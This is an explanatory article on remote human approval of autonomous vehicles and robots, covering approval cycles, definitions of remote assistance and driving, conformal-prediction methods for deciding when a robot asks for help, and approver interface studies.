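# Remote human approval of autonomous robots in the field

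## Remote approval and how it differs from remote control

In remote human approval, a robot steers itself and does most of its work unaided. When it meets a situation its software cannot resolve, it stops and asks a person elsewhere whether to go on. Driverless taxis and trucks, delivery robots and some farm machines work this way. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard behind much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A person far away looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

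That person is the approver. The car's message is an approval request, which asks someone to confirm a fact or permit an action before the robot continues. The approval is the answer that lets it continue. The approver did not steer the car, which drove itself before and after the request. Real obstacles can be more unusual than a bag. Fortune (2025) reported that a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat. Its sensors could identify a human pedestrian, but its training had not prepared it for goats.

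### The approval cycle

In letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described how they handle such moments. The companies were describing themselves to a politician who had asked pointed questions, so their accounts call for some caution, but they all describe much the same sequence. Motional, a robotaxi company, gives the fullest example. One of its cars meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, stops safely, and sends the company's centre an account of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if the way is clear.

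Every later step in the cycle depends on the robot first detecting a reason to ask. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes recommended practice, uses the word "triggers" for conditions beyond what a driving system was designed to handle. Robotics 24/7 describes a simple trigger in warehouse arms from the firm Plus One, which call a human "crew chief" whenever the software's confidence in its next pick falls below a threshold. Waymo's cars may ask about an ambiguous scene even when they could confidently proceed. No threshold helps, though, when the software misreads the scene but its confidence stays high. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman said that frequent calls for help are expensive, but that the danger lies in the vehicle that should have called and is "driving confused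 without realizing it".

Next the robot makes itself safe by reaching a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains. A car may reach this condition on the shoulder, but it may also stop in its lane with traffic coming up behind. Not every request begins from a full minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in front of a bag is still ready to resume its trip, and Waymo's cars keep making their own driving decisions while a request is open.

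The robot then sends the approver its question along with supporting evidence. Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows its approvers what the vehicle's sensors pick up, including sound, and the action the software intends to take. Motional's agents get data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. The robot waits for a response. According to Waymo's letter, the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question itself before the agent answers.

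Before acting on a human's answer, the robot runs its own test of that answer, called a robot-side check, and may refuse to act. May Mobility, whose agents approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes, writes that the driving system can reject, adjust or delay what an agent suggests. Waymo points to a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Zoox makes the strongest claim, that its robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the approver is looking at outdated pictures.

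A robot's own checks can catch a remote human's mistake when the robot can perceive the problem itself, such as a cyclist in its path, but they are weakest on the question the robot needed a human to answer. On January 12, 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, approached a stopped school bus that had its red lights on and its stop signs out. According to *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Because the query was about the signals themselves, the car's software presumably had no firm basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

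If the answer passes, the robot acts. Otherwise it stays where it is, and someone may have to go out to it, as Motional's field staff do when remote help fails. Koopman lists similar steps but adds that a skilled person must be free, understand the scene, and have the authority to act or to pass the matter to someone who has it. The companies tend to take these conditions for granted in their accounts.

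### Monitoring, assistance and driving

People outside the industry tend to confuse the several jobs a distant person might do for a robot, while the companies have their own reasons for keeping them separate. Monitoring means taking in and processing data about a vehicle or its surroundings in real time, which an approver need not do. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from mere receptivity, since a person who notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone was not necessarily monitoring it. The standard uses this comparison for people inside partly automated cars, but it fits approvers well. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the company's agents only respond to requests and do not continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles. At Zoox, however, the team that answers requests also monitors the fleet.

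Approval is a form of remote assistance. SAE defines remote assistance as a distant person giving a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle performs the whole driving task throughout. Identifying the empty bag and drawing a new path around roadworks are both remote assistance, but only the first is approval in the narrow sense, because the person who draws a path contributes a plan of their own. Some German researchers classify approval differently, putting the release of a waiting vehicle in a separate class called "remote intervention", along with ordering a safe stop.

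In remote driving, a person at a distance does some or all of the driving in real time, including braking, steering and acceleration, and can overrule the automation. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its operators can take direct control of a robotaxi only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Research robots for disaster sites are often designed to pass control back and forth between human and software. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested systems that switch between human steering and autonomous navigation during a task. When only the human could switch, people and robots together navigated better than under pure remote control. When the software could also switch, trials on a physical robot showed a "conflict for control" between the human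 and the software. Remote approval avoids this conflict because control never passes between them.

The line between approving and driving is less clear than these definitions suggest. One of SAE's examples is a car that parks itself while its owner stands outside and holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the way, the owner lets go and the car stops. SAE classes the owner as a remote driver because the manoeuvre depends on the owner watching, even though holding the button looks like continuous approval. The British national standards body's definition (BSI, 2023) similarly says that people beyond line of sight are driving remotely if they monitor the road in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, even if they never touch a control.

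### Where the human input enters the machine

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a sharper test based on what the vehicle does with the human input, rather than on what the person does or what equipment they use. They divide driving software into Sense, Plan and Act stages. At the Sense stage, the software turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move. At the Plan stage, it picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, and computes a path and a speed. At the Act stage, controllers and actuators turn the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The person is giving remote assistance if the vehicle processes their input only at the Sense or Plan stage, and is driving if the input goes to the Act stage.

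Shi and colleagues give the example of a car that stops because its software cannot determine whether it can drive over something ahead, perhaps a shadow or a road marking that it has mistaken for an obstacle. A remote person sits at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals. If the person keeps the wheel straight and continues forward, the software could interpret this as "there is nothing there", and if the person steers around the spot, as "there is an obstacle". The wheel does not steer the car and serves only to answer a yes/no question. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, the person has assisted without driving, but a definition based on equipment would wrongly classify this as remote driving.

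The test is just as useful for prompts that might actually be remote driving. Waymo states that it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool, so far unused outside training, for a car stranded in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. This is assistance if the car's planner takes the prompt as a suggestion and works out the movement itself, but it is driving, even at 2 mph, if the angle and speed go straight to the controllers. Waymo's description is not detailed enough to tell which happens, and an outsider cannot apply the test without knowing how the software works inside. The test also assumes that the software has distinct stages, which are harder to identify in systems that use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands.

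Shi and colleagues also disagree with the British (BSI) definition. They treat monitoring as part of whichever task it serves, not as a separate form of remote operation, and they count a person who notices a defect and deactivates the vehicle as an assistant. Someone who watches a video feed with a finger on a stop button could therefore be a remote driver under the BSI wording and a remote assistant under theirs. The two definitions agree on approvers who wait to be asked, since BSI also excludes driving and immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. German law fits Shi and colleagues' scheme as well, because it requires the vehicle to verify any manoeuvre that its supervisor releases.

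Remote assistance can still cause harm. Shi and colleagues note that when an assistant declares an area drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had already detected, and can then no longer be relied on to avoid a collision there. They require continuous human monitoring in such cases, where the answer takes the vehicle beyond the conditions it was designed for. If the bag in SAE's example had held a brick, the approver's yes, though given entirely at the Sense stage, would have removed the only reason the car had stopped. Koopman describes this role as casting a vote in how the system behaves and argues that it carries responsibility for safety. The school bus case supports him. The criterion identifies who is driving, but the outcome can also depend on the judgment of someone who is not.

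### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight also rely heavily on the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that "human in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement. That meaning is vague, yet the phrase also appears in US policy on nuclear weapons. A scale of automation levels in SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, is more precise. At the fifth level, which corresponds to approval in the loop, the computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves". At the sixth, which corresponds to supervision on the loop, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action and proceeds if there is no veto.

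In-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements can feel almost identical while the approver is at the screen and paying attention, but they differ when nobody answers. Suppose two delivery robots at a kerb each propose to cross while the approver is away. The in-the-loop robot is still waiting when the approver returns, but the on-the-loop robot has crossed. Unless the system records whether anyone was looking, the second robot's log will contain no objection, just as it would if someone had carefully reviewed the crossing and allowed it.

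Treating silence as refusal is the safer default wherever a robot can safely stand still. Aurora applies this principle to its trucks. If no specialist responds to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. The drawback is stranded vehicles and late deliveries. A machine that cannot wait indefinitely, such as a drone running low on battery, must respond to refusal with a specific action that needs no human permission, such as landing.

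Waymo's practice fits neither phrase neatly, because a car may ask for advice and then decide before anyone replies, without waiting for approval or giving anyone a veto. This is a reason to be wary when a robot is said to have "a human in the loop" without further detail. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, says that people who use the phrase often fail to specify which loop they mean, and that it can refer to anything from high-level strategy to split-second operation. An approver is normally in the loop for a single decision but not for steering and braking. Zoox similarly writes that its staff are not "in the loop" until a request reaches them.

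### The robots and their approvers in 2026

Most of the well-documented approvers work in dedicated rooms for robotaxi and trucking companies. May Mobility's are at its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, Motional's are in Las Vegas, and Aurora's are in Pittsburgh and in Coppell, Texas, while Waymo divides the work between Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Delivery robots are moving from remote driving towards the same model. Jones (2026) reports in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco Robotics, which had relied on remote human drivers, is launching a robot that runs autonomously. Other approvers have no control room. A farmer may respond to a John Deere tractor from a phone while doing other work. An older article in The Robot Report describes a support firm whose operators in Bangalore helped hotel and warehouse robots that ran into problems.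 When the operators could not solve a problem remotely, they called the hotel's front desk or the warehouse foreman, for example to retrieve a robot that a drunken wedding guest had dragged down a hotel corridor.

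## Choosing which actions a person must check

A driverless taxi makes far more choices on one trip than an approver could review, so its designers must decide in advance which ones will involve a person. They can list actions that always need permission, have the robot measure its own uncertainty and request approval when it is high, or rely on a person to notice trouble and step in unprompted. One system may use all three. Shi and colleagues allow for this in their account, where either the driving system or the remote operator can start remote assistance.

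### Actions that always need permission

A fixed list of actions that need approval is easy to write and audit. A drone operator might require permission for every take-off and every flight over a road, even when the drone's software reports high confidence. For automated vehicles, *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) includes two such fixed steps. A remote operator must connect to the vehicle and test the link before automated driving starts. If the vehicle begins a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition while nobody is monitoring it, it automatically sends the operator a request.

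A list covers only what its writers thought of. Probably no one at Serve Robotics had written an entry for baby goats, for example. A list also doesn't account for circumstances, so a take-off from an empty field on a calm morning produces the same request as one beside a playground. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns against flooding an operator with questions, and a long list can easily do so.

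A list of actions that need approval works only if the robot can recognise when an entry applies. A robot required to ask before passing a stopped school bus will not ask if its software has classified the bus as a parked lorry. Entries triggered by the robot's own actions, such as taking off or starting a blade, are more reliable in this respect than entries triggered by what it detects.

### Asking when the robot is unsure

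The second approach is to let the robot handle easy cases alone and refer doubtful ones to a person, as Plus One's warehouse arms do with a confidence threshold. The threshold is hard to set because a neural network that reports 80% confidence may be right far less often than that.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes how to set the threshold so that the error rate has a known limit. The method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a large language model to plan their next step. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

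KnowNo turns the decision into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four candidate steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. Language models often give a wrong answer a high probability, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works out from past cases how low an option's probability must be before the robot can safely ignore it.

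The designers first collect calibration cases, which are situations like those the robot will meet, each marked with the correct answer. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means the model rated that answer as unlikely. For example, if the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

Next they sort the scores from smallest to largest. With N calibration cases and an error limit of ε, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. With 19 cases and a 10% limit, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score.

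Suppose that score is 0.70. In a new situation, the robot's set of plausible actions contains every option that scores 0.70 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl and very little to anything else, both bowls are in the set and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85, the set holds a single action and the robot goes ahead. The robot also asks the person for help if the set is empty.

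The 18th score is chosen because of how the new case could rank among the old ones. With the new case added to the 19 old ones, there are 20 scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places (ignoring ties). The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%, and whenever it is, the correct action is in the set. With fewer than nine old cases, this method cannot achieve a 10% limit, because the formula gives a position past the end of the list and the robot would have to ask every time.

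The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model leads to more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older model biased towards the options labelled D and E, the planner still met its 85% target on a set of kitchen tasks, but it asked for help in 86% of them instead of 67%.

### What the guarantee covers

In the worked example, the guarantee is that the set has at least a 90% probability of containing the correct action for a new case drawn from the same distribution as the calibration cases. That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, but in practice they draw one and keep it. A formula from Ren and colleagues implies that, with only 19 cases, about one calibration set in a hundred would bring the true probability below roughly 70%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold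 to compensate for this variation. They state that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set, the robot completes at least the target share of new tasks. Labelling 400 examples took them about four hours for tasks with several steps.

Even with the right action in the set, the robot completes the task only if several other assumptions hold, and these matter a good deal outdoors. The person must pick the correct action whenever the robot offers it, the scene description given to the language model must be correct, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. A delivery robot calibrated in July and sent out in the first snow of winter violates this last assumption, and its owners will get no warning from the method.

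Approvers make mistakes, as the assistant in the Austin school bus case did. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) simulates this with a scripted human who names the true cause of a robot's failure 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If a robot asks for help on 60% of its tasks and 5% of the answers are wrong, up to three more tasks in every hundred fail, which raises a conformal guarantee's failure limit from 10% to 13%.

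The 10% limit on failures applies to all tasks, including those in which a person helped. If the robot asks about 600 of 1,000 tasks and handles the other 400 alone, the limit permits 100 failures. Even if all 100 occur among the 400, making a quarter of the unchecked actions wrong, the guarantee still holds. The limit also counts all errors equally, so putting an apple in the wrong bin counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

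The physical tests came close to their targets but required many questions. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. For tasks with several steps, the score for each calibration case comes from the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. With a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot finished only 76% of the tasks because it failed to carry out some correct plans.

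### Newer robots that ask

KnowNo chooses from a short menu of steps written in words. Many newer robots instead run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a menu. Their errors tend to build up gradually, for example as a gripper drifts away from its object.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, tested whether a robot could use the uncertainty inside such a network to decide when to ask for help. They recorded 160 attempts by a robot arm at four tasks in a toy kitchen, and an expert marked every step at which the arm's action did not advance the task. They then compared two triggers for asking. One used conformal prediction to set a threshold on a single uncertainty score for each step, with a limit of 20% on missed calls for help. The other was a small classifier, trained on the expert's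 labels, that used the changes in uncertainty within each step.

The conformal trigger stayed within its limit, missing about 18% of the steps that needed help. But it was nearly useless, because about two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary and its overall accuracy was 48%. Its limit applies only to missed steps, so it can still raise many false alarms. The classifier missed slightly more steps, about 22%, but 80% of its requests were justified. Karli and colleagues also trained the classifier only on whether each whole attempt succeeded, which takes much less work than labelling steps. That version rarely raised a false alarm but missed about four-fifths of the steps that needed help. In another 469 attempts with moved or unfamiliar objects, the conformal guarantee no longer applied and both triggers got worse. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's labels involved some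 judgment, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between the two triggers.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) stays closer to KnowNo and also uses a menu of options. The software samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then chooses among the movements and an extra option, "none of the above". If conformal prediction leaves one movement in the set, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin the cup should go in. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over and corrects the arm by hand.

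Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases with an 85% target and tried it on a real arm that sorted cups and inserted a table leg into a hole. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. For the table leg, the three figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Disagreement was a poor trigger because there are many good ways to pick up a cup, so networks that differ over the movement may all be about to succeed. The count includes a spoken question as a single step but excludes the time a person spends only watching, so the system's small advantage over the human watcher probably understates the labour saved.

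All of these thresholds act on single decisions, but an owner usually cares whether the whole job gets done. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold from failures of whole tasks. The robot runs through the calibration tasks once for every candidate threshold, with an expert helping whenever it asks. A threshold qualifies only if a robot whose true failure rate was at the limit would be very unlikely to fail so few of the tasks. The method then uses the qualifying threshold that led to the fewest requests for help.

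The test is demanding. With 100 calibration tasks, a 10% limit, ten candidate thresholds and a 5% overall chance of a wrong certificate, a threshold would qualify only if it led to two failures or fewer. Liu and colleagues report that task success rose by 9 to 11 percentage points over the same kind of robot without requests, and that they met the target in most settings. These results came from simulations, though, and running every threshold through every task would be much harder with a robot on real streets.

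### What a check is worth

Conformal prediction can hold errors to 10%, but deciding whether 10% is the right limit, or whether a particular question is worth asking, requires weighing the value of a check against the burden of the interruption. The value of a check is the probability that the proposed action is faulty, multiplied by the loss if the fault goes through and by the approver's detection rate (the share of unsafe proposals the approver rejects).

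Take an action with a 0.5% chance of causing a $2,000 loss. Without a check the expected loss is $10. An approver who catches 80% of faults removes $8 of it, so the check is worth $8:

0.005 × $2,000 × 0.80 = $8

The robot should ask for approval if stopping and waiting costs less than the check is worth. The approver's pay is often a small part of that cost. At $30 an hour, a 30-second answer costs 25 cents. Blocking a lane or keeping a passenger waiting may cost much more, and stopping in traffic is itself a risk. Approvers also reject some safe proposals. If they reject 2% of safe proposals (the false rejection rate) and each needless rejection costs a $50 trip, the value of the check falls by about another dollar.

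The same sum can be run backwards to find the threshold. If a check costs $4 in all, it pays for itself on a $2,000 loss once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.25%. For a $200 loss the chance must exceed 2.5%. A single confidence threshold for every action is therefore hard to defend, since it asks too often about cheap mistakes or too rarely about expensive ones. (Where approvers are scarce, the same calculation can help to rank the requests that are waiting.)

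If an error would lose $2 million, the break-even chance of error is one in 400,000. A few hundred calibration cases are too few to verify a robot's estimate of its own error rate at that level. Actions with potential losses that large belong on the fixed list, where the decision to ask does not depend on the estimate.

Robots can resolve some uncertain choices without a person's help. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a team of robots that cannot narrow its options to one plausible action first replans, with the robots choosing in a different order. If that fails, a person can pick one of the plausible actions or halt the operation. Replanning takes computing time, which may become the bottleneck in a large team.

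### When a person notices first

The third route needs no list or estimate of uncertainty, but someone has to watch and recognise trouble on a screen. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how well 27 people did this while supervising a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The study used the same control software and interface as a real team in an underground robotics competition. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced.

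In every tunnel the robot eventually ran into a planned difficulty, such as a dead end or a slope it could not climb. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and Jiang and colleagues later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have covered after each intervention.

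Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, usually because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. Experienced participants gave it more time to recover, though one admitted to stepping in too soon, when the robot seemed about to correct itself. The groups that waited longer also had better results. The robot covered more ground after an experienced or intermediate participant intervened than it did alone, while novices' interventions made no significant difference. In the first tunnel, novice and intermediate participants sent the robot into a narrow passage where it was likely to struggle.

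Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. Of the 27 participants, 19 rated their confidence. Novices gave themselves 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8, and the intermediate group 4.2, even though the intermediate group's interventions worked considerably better than the novices'. Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather have the robot ask for help than spot the problem themselves.

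The third tunnel is the most useful for judging this route. The robot never got properly stuck there, but late in the run it reached an intersection and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Few people noticed, and on average the robot did better when left alone. People were good at spotting a robot that had stopped moving, which a simple timer could also detect, but bad at spotting one that was moving smoothly in the wrong direction.

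The study is small, and Jiang and colleagues call it exploratory. Five experienced people are too few to represent a profession, and participants could intervene only once per tunnel, while a real supervisor would make a second attempt. Each person supplied four interventions, but the reported tests appear to treat all 108 as independent. If so, the differences between groups are less certain than the tests suggest. Participants also knew to watch for difficulties, and each short run contained one, whereas a supervisor on a night shift may wait hours for the first.

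### The robot that is wrong and never asks

The hardest case for any of these triggers is a robot that is confident but wrong. In conformal prediction, this means the robot's set contains only one action, and that action is wrong. The method allows a certain number of these errors but can't identify them. The cost rule misses them too. If the true chance of a $2,000 loss is 0.5% but the robot estimates 0.01%, the check appears to be worth only 16 cents, and the robot proceeds without asking.

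Yuan and colleagues found that when every available movement was bad, a vision-language model without calibration might still choose one instead of rejecting them all. *CalVLA* (2026) describes real robots that miss a grasp and continue to issue confident actions as though they were holding the object. This happens because the network learns to imitate demonstrated movements, and imitation alone does not teach it whether an attempt will succeed. *CalVLA* therefore trains the network further on the outcomes of its own attempts, so that the probabilities it assigns to its movements carry some information about failure.

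Another remedy is a warning system that doesn't depend on how confident the robot's controller is. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, had a person watch recordings of a robot and flag unsafe behaviour. From the flags they worked out which situations tend to come before an error, and their system sounds a warning when the robot enters one. The system could detect when a small drone was going to miss a gate it had to fly through. The guarantee on missed warnings holds only if future errors resemble past ones.

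People can also correct a robot's overconfidence while it works. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), the robot asks for help when its uncertainty is high and otherwise acts on its own, though a person may occasionally step in. Each correction is evidence that the robot's uncertainty estimate was too low, so the method updates the estimate, which the robot uses to determine when to ask next.

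These methods work better in a laboratory than on a road. A warning system that relies on the same cameras as the driving software may fail along with it, and so may any list entry that depends on recognising an object. The remaining safeguard is a person who happens to be watching. Under the control-centre framework, staff can call in an operator when a vehicle behaves oddly without reporting a fault. Waymo's agents do not fill this role because they respond only to requests, and a car that misreads the road without registering any uncertainty can hit something before anyone receives one.

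## What the approver sees and can answer

An approver knows little about the scene beyond what the robot's request shows. A request contains a question, evidence such as images and a map, a set of possible answers, and often a proposal from the robot. The system also has a rule for what the robot does if nobody answers, and it keeps a record of the exchange. If one of these parts is poor, even an alert and competent approver can give a bad answer.

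### The parts of a request

A tractor may stop in front of a dark patch on the ground because its software cannot tell whether the patch is a ditch or a shadow. Miller, in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, gives this as an example of the exceptions that farm machines will always meet. If the tractor asks "Resume work?", the approver has to guess why it stopped, and may look at the wrong part of the picture and say yes in good faith. Asking "Is the marked patch a shadow?" avoids that. It also helps to ask about one fact at a time. The query in the Austin school bus case concerned a school bus with active signals, so a "no" could have meant that there was no school bus or that its signals were off.

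The evidence has to fit on a screen, so designers must leave things out. Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, collected 57 items of information from existing interfaces and asked nine people with at least a year's experience in remote operation to rate each as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Five rated them for remote driving and four for remote assistance. All four in the assistance group rated the camera video, the vehicle's speed and an indicator of who is in control as necessary while the operator is helping. A map, the vehicle's predicted path and a warning of predicted collisions each averaged 1.75, while oil level and mileage scored 0.

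The experts' ratings averaged only 0.75 for displaying the software's confidence and 0.50 for displaying an explanation of its behaviour. This is surprising, since both could show an approver why the vehicle sent a request. But the experts were rating permanent displays, so they may still have wanted a short statement of the reason when a request arrives. Across all items, the driving group's ratings averaged 0.22 points higher than the assistance group's. The assistance group gave more weight to maps and routes, and the driving group to highlighted signs, traffic lights and road users. The groups were so small that one person changing a rating by one step shifts an average by 0.20 or 0.25, so differences on single items mean little.

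Wolf and Diermeyer then built a click-through screen and tried it on 36 people, who guided a car along about 50 metres of an American street by clicking on photographs. One version showed the same information throughout, and the other hid some of it until the car needed help. People took 65 seconds on average with the changing screen and 77 with the fixed one, and they rated the changing screen easier to use. But everyone used the fixed screen first and then repeated the same scenario with the changing one, so practice could explain the whole gain. A third of the participants saw no difference between the two screens, and four complained that both contained too much information.

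Even a good picture doesn't show the approver what led up to the problem. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a tablet interface for guiding driverless cars on the assumption that an operator usually joins without knowing this history. The screen therefore lists road signs the car has already passed and circles the reason for the stop in red. One of the 14 experts who tried it especially liked the signs because an operator arrives "from nowhere".

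If the robot has a proposal, the approver needs to see where it leads. Tener and Lanir draw the car's future path on the road ahead and lengthen it as the car speeds up. For the tractor at the dark patch, a line to the left of the patch is not enough if the picture cuts off the ground that the plough will cross. (Some designs hold the proposal back until the person has judged the scene, to keep the two judgments separate.)

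The possible answers should include "cannot tell". Without it, an approver with a blurred picture must either guess or not answer. The effect of not answering depends on the machine. The tractor can wait in its field and lose only time, but in the motorway road works simulated in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), a car left waiting too long caused a traffic jam in its lane. An approver who can see the queue growing has a reason to answer quickly, even if the evidence isn't good enough.

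Wolf and Diermeyer used their interviews to derive a 12-step process that starts when the vehicle recognises a problem and ends when it and the operator disconnect. None of the steps covers unanswered requests or record-keeping. If a record contained only the word "approved", an investigator could not tell whether a hazard such as a ditch was visible to the approver. A useful record would include the wording of the request, the pictures as they appeared on the approver's screen, the time the sensors captured them, the proposal, the answer, how long the request was open and what the robot then did.

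### Four forms of answer

The tractor could ask the approver whether the same dark patch is a shadow, ask permission to pass it on the left, offer several routes, or have the approver draw one.

| Form of answer | Speed | What it conveys | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a fact | Probably the fastest: one look, one tap | A single fact, which the robot then uses in its own plan | Misreading the picture, or answering correctly when the question misses the danger |
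| Permission for a manoeuvre | Slower, since the person has to check a whole path | Consent to everything in the plan, while a "no" offers no alternative | Approving the plan after checking only part of it |
| Choice among options | Slower with each added option | A preference among the options on offer | Picking the least bad option when all are bad |
| Path drawn by the person | Usually the slowest | A full route, including knowledge the robot lacks | Slips of the hand, misjudged gaps, and a route that is out of date once something moves |

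Information theory gives rough estimates for the third column. A yes or no carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a coin toss. A choice among three routes and "none of these" carries at most two bits. Ten points on a map, each in one of 100 distinguishable spots, carry at most about 66. If 99 of every 100 yes-or-no requests end in a yes, the average answer carries only about 0.08 bits, because the robot could nearly always have predicted it. A yes or no has the same one-bit limit whether it answers a factual question or a request for permission, but a mistaken permission allows a whole manoeuvre, including parts the approver may not have thought about.

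Colley and colleagues compared choosing a suggested path, clicking a series of waypoints, and drawing a path by dragging the mouse. Their 23 participants, who had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation, guided simulated cars through the road works using a mouse and a 27-inch monitor. When choosing, they had up to three suggested paths. Each person used every method with one, two, three and four cars needing guidance at once, for a total of 30 requests, and had 120 seconds to resolve each batch. Getting a car through the 600-metre stretch without zooming out took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing.

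Suggested paths did best on nearly every measure. They scored 82 out of 100 for usability, against 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing. Workload averaged 6.1 for suggested paths, 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing, on a 20-point scale where lower is better. Cars waited least for attention with suggested paths and longest with drawing. Drawing also left the most requests unresolved, particularly when four cars sent requests at once. Cars stayed closer to the middle of the lane with suggested paths, but this measure probably favours that method, since the software's forward paths presumably follow the lanes. The satisfaction result is unclear because the paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with suggested paths, while its results section gives them the best score, on a scale where lower is better.

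A larger limitation is that at least one of the suggested paths was always right, so the experiment measured how quickly people accept good suggestions, but not how often they notice when the suggestions are bad. It also left out transmission delay and did not test simple yes or no questions, so the first two speeds in the table are inferences. Colley and colleagues recommend suggested paths as the default, with waypoints for when no suggestion works. An approver still has to notice that other answers exist. One participant asked for an option to drive backwards, which the interface already had.

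Tener and Lanir offer the operator ready-made commands such as "Bypass from Left" and "Reroute", which the software selects to suit the problem it has detected. If the software misidentifies the problem, the operator can open a full list of commands. The operator can also plot a route on a map, or select an object and label it as free space, a static object or a moving one. Fourteen experts each spent about 90 minutes with a prototype of 175 linked screens, resolving a police roadblock, a merge into heavy traffic and an obstacle in the road. Twelve of them had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, and the other two had helped to develop such systems.

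All but one of the experts considered commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a car, though one of them estimated that commands would cover only seven cases in ten. Overall usability scored 2.78 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, close to the benchmark of 2.82 from other systems. Information quality scored 3.46, somewhat worse than its benchmark of 3.02. On a scale from −2 to 2, the experts gave the system 0.89 for usefulness and 1.05 for satisfaction. The experts based these opinions on a series of still images. The study did not compare the speed or accuracy of commands with that of other methods.

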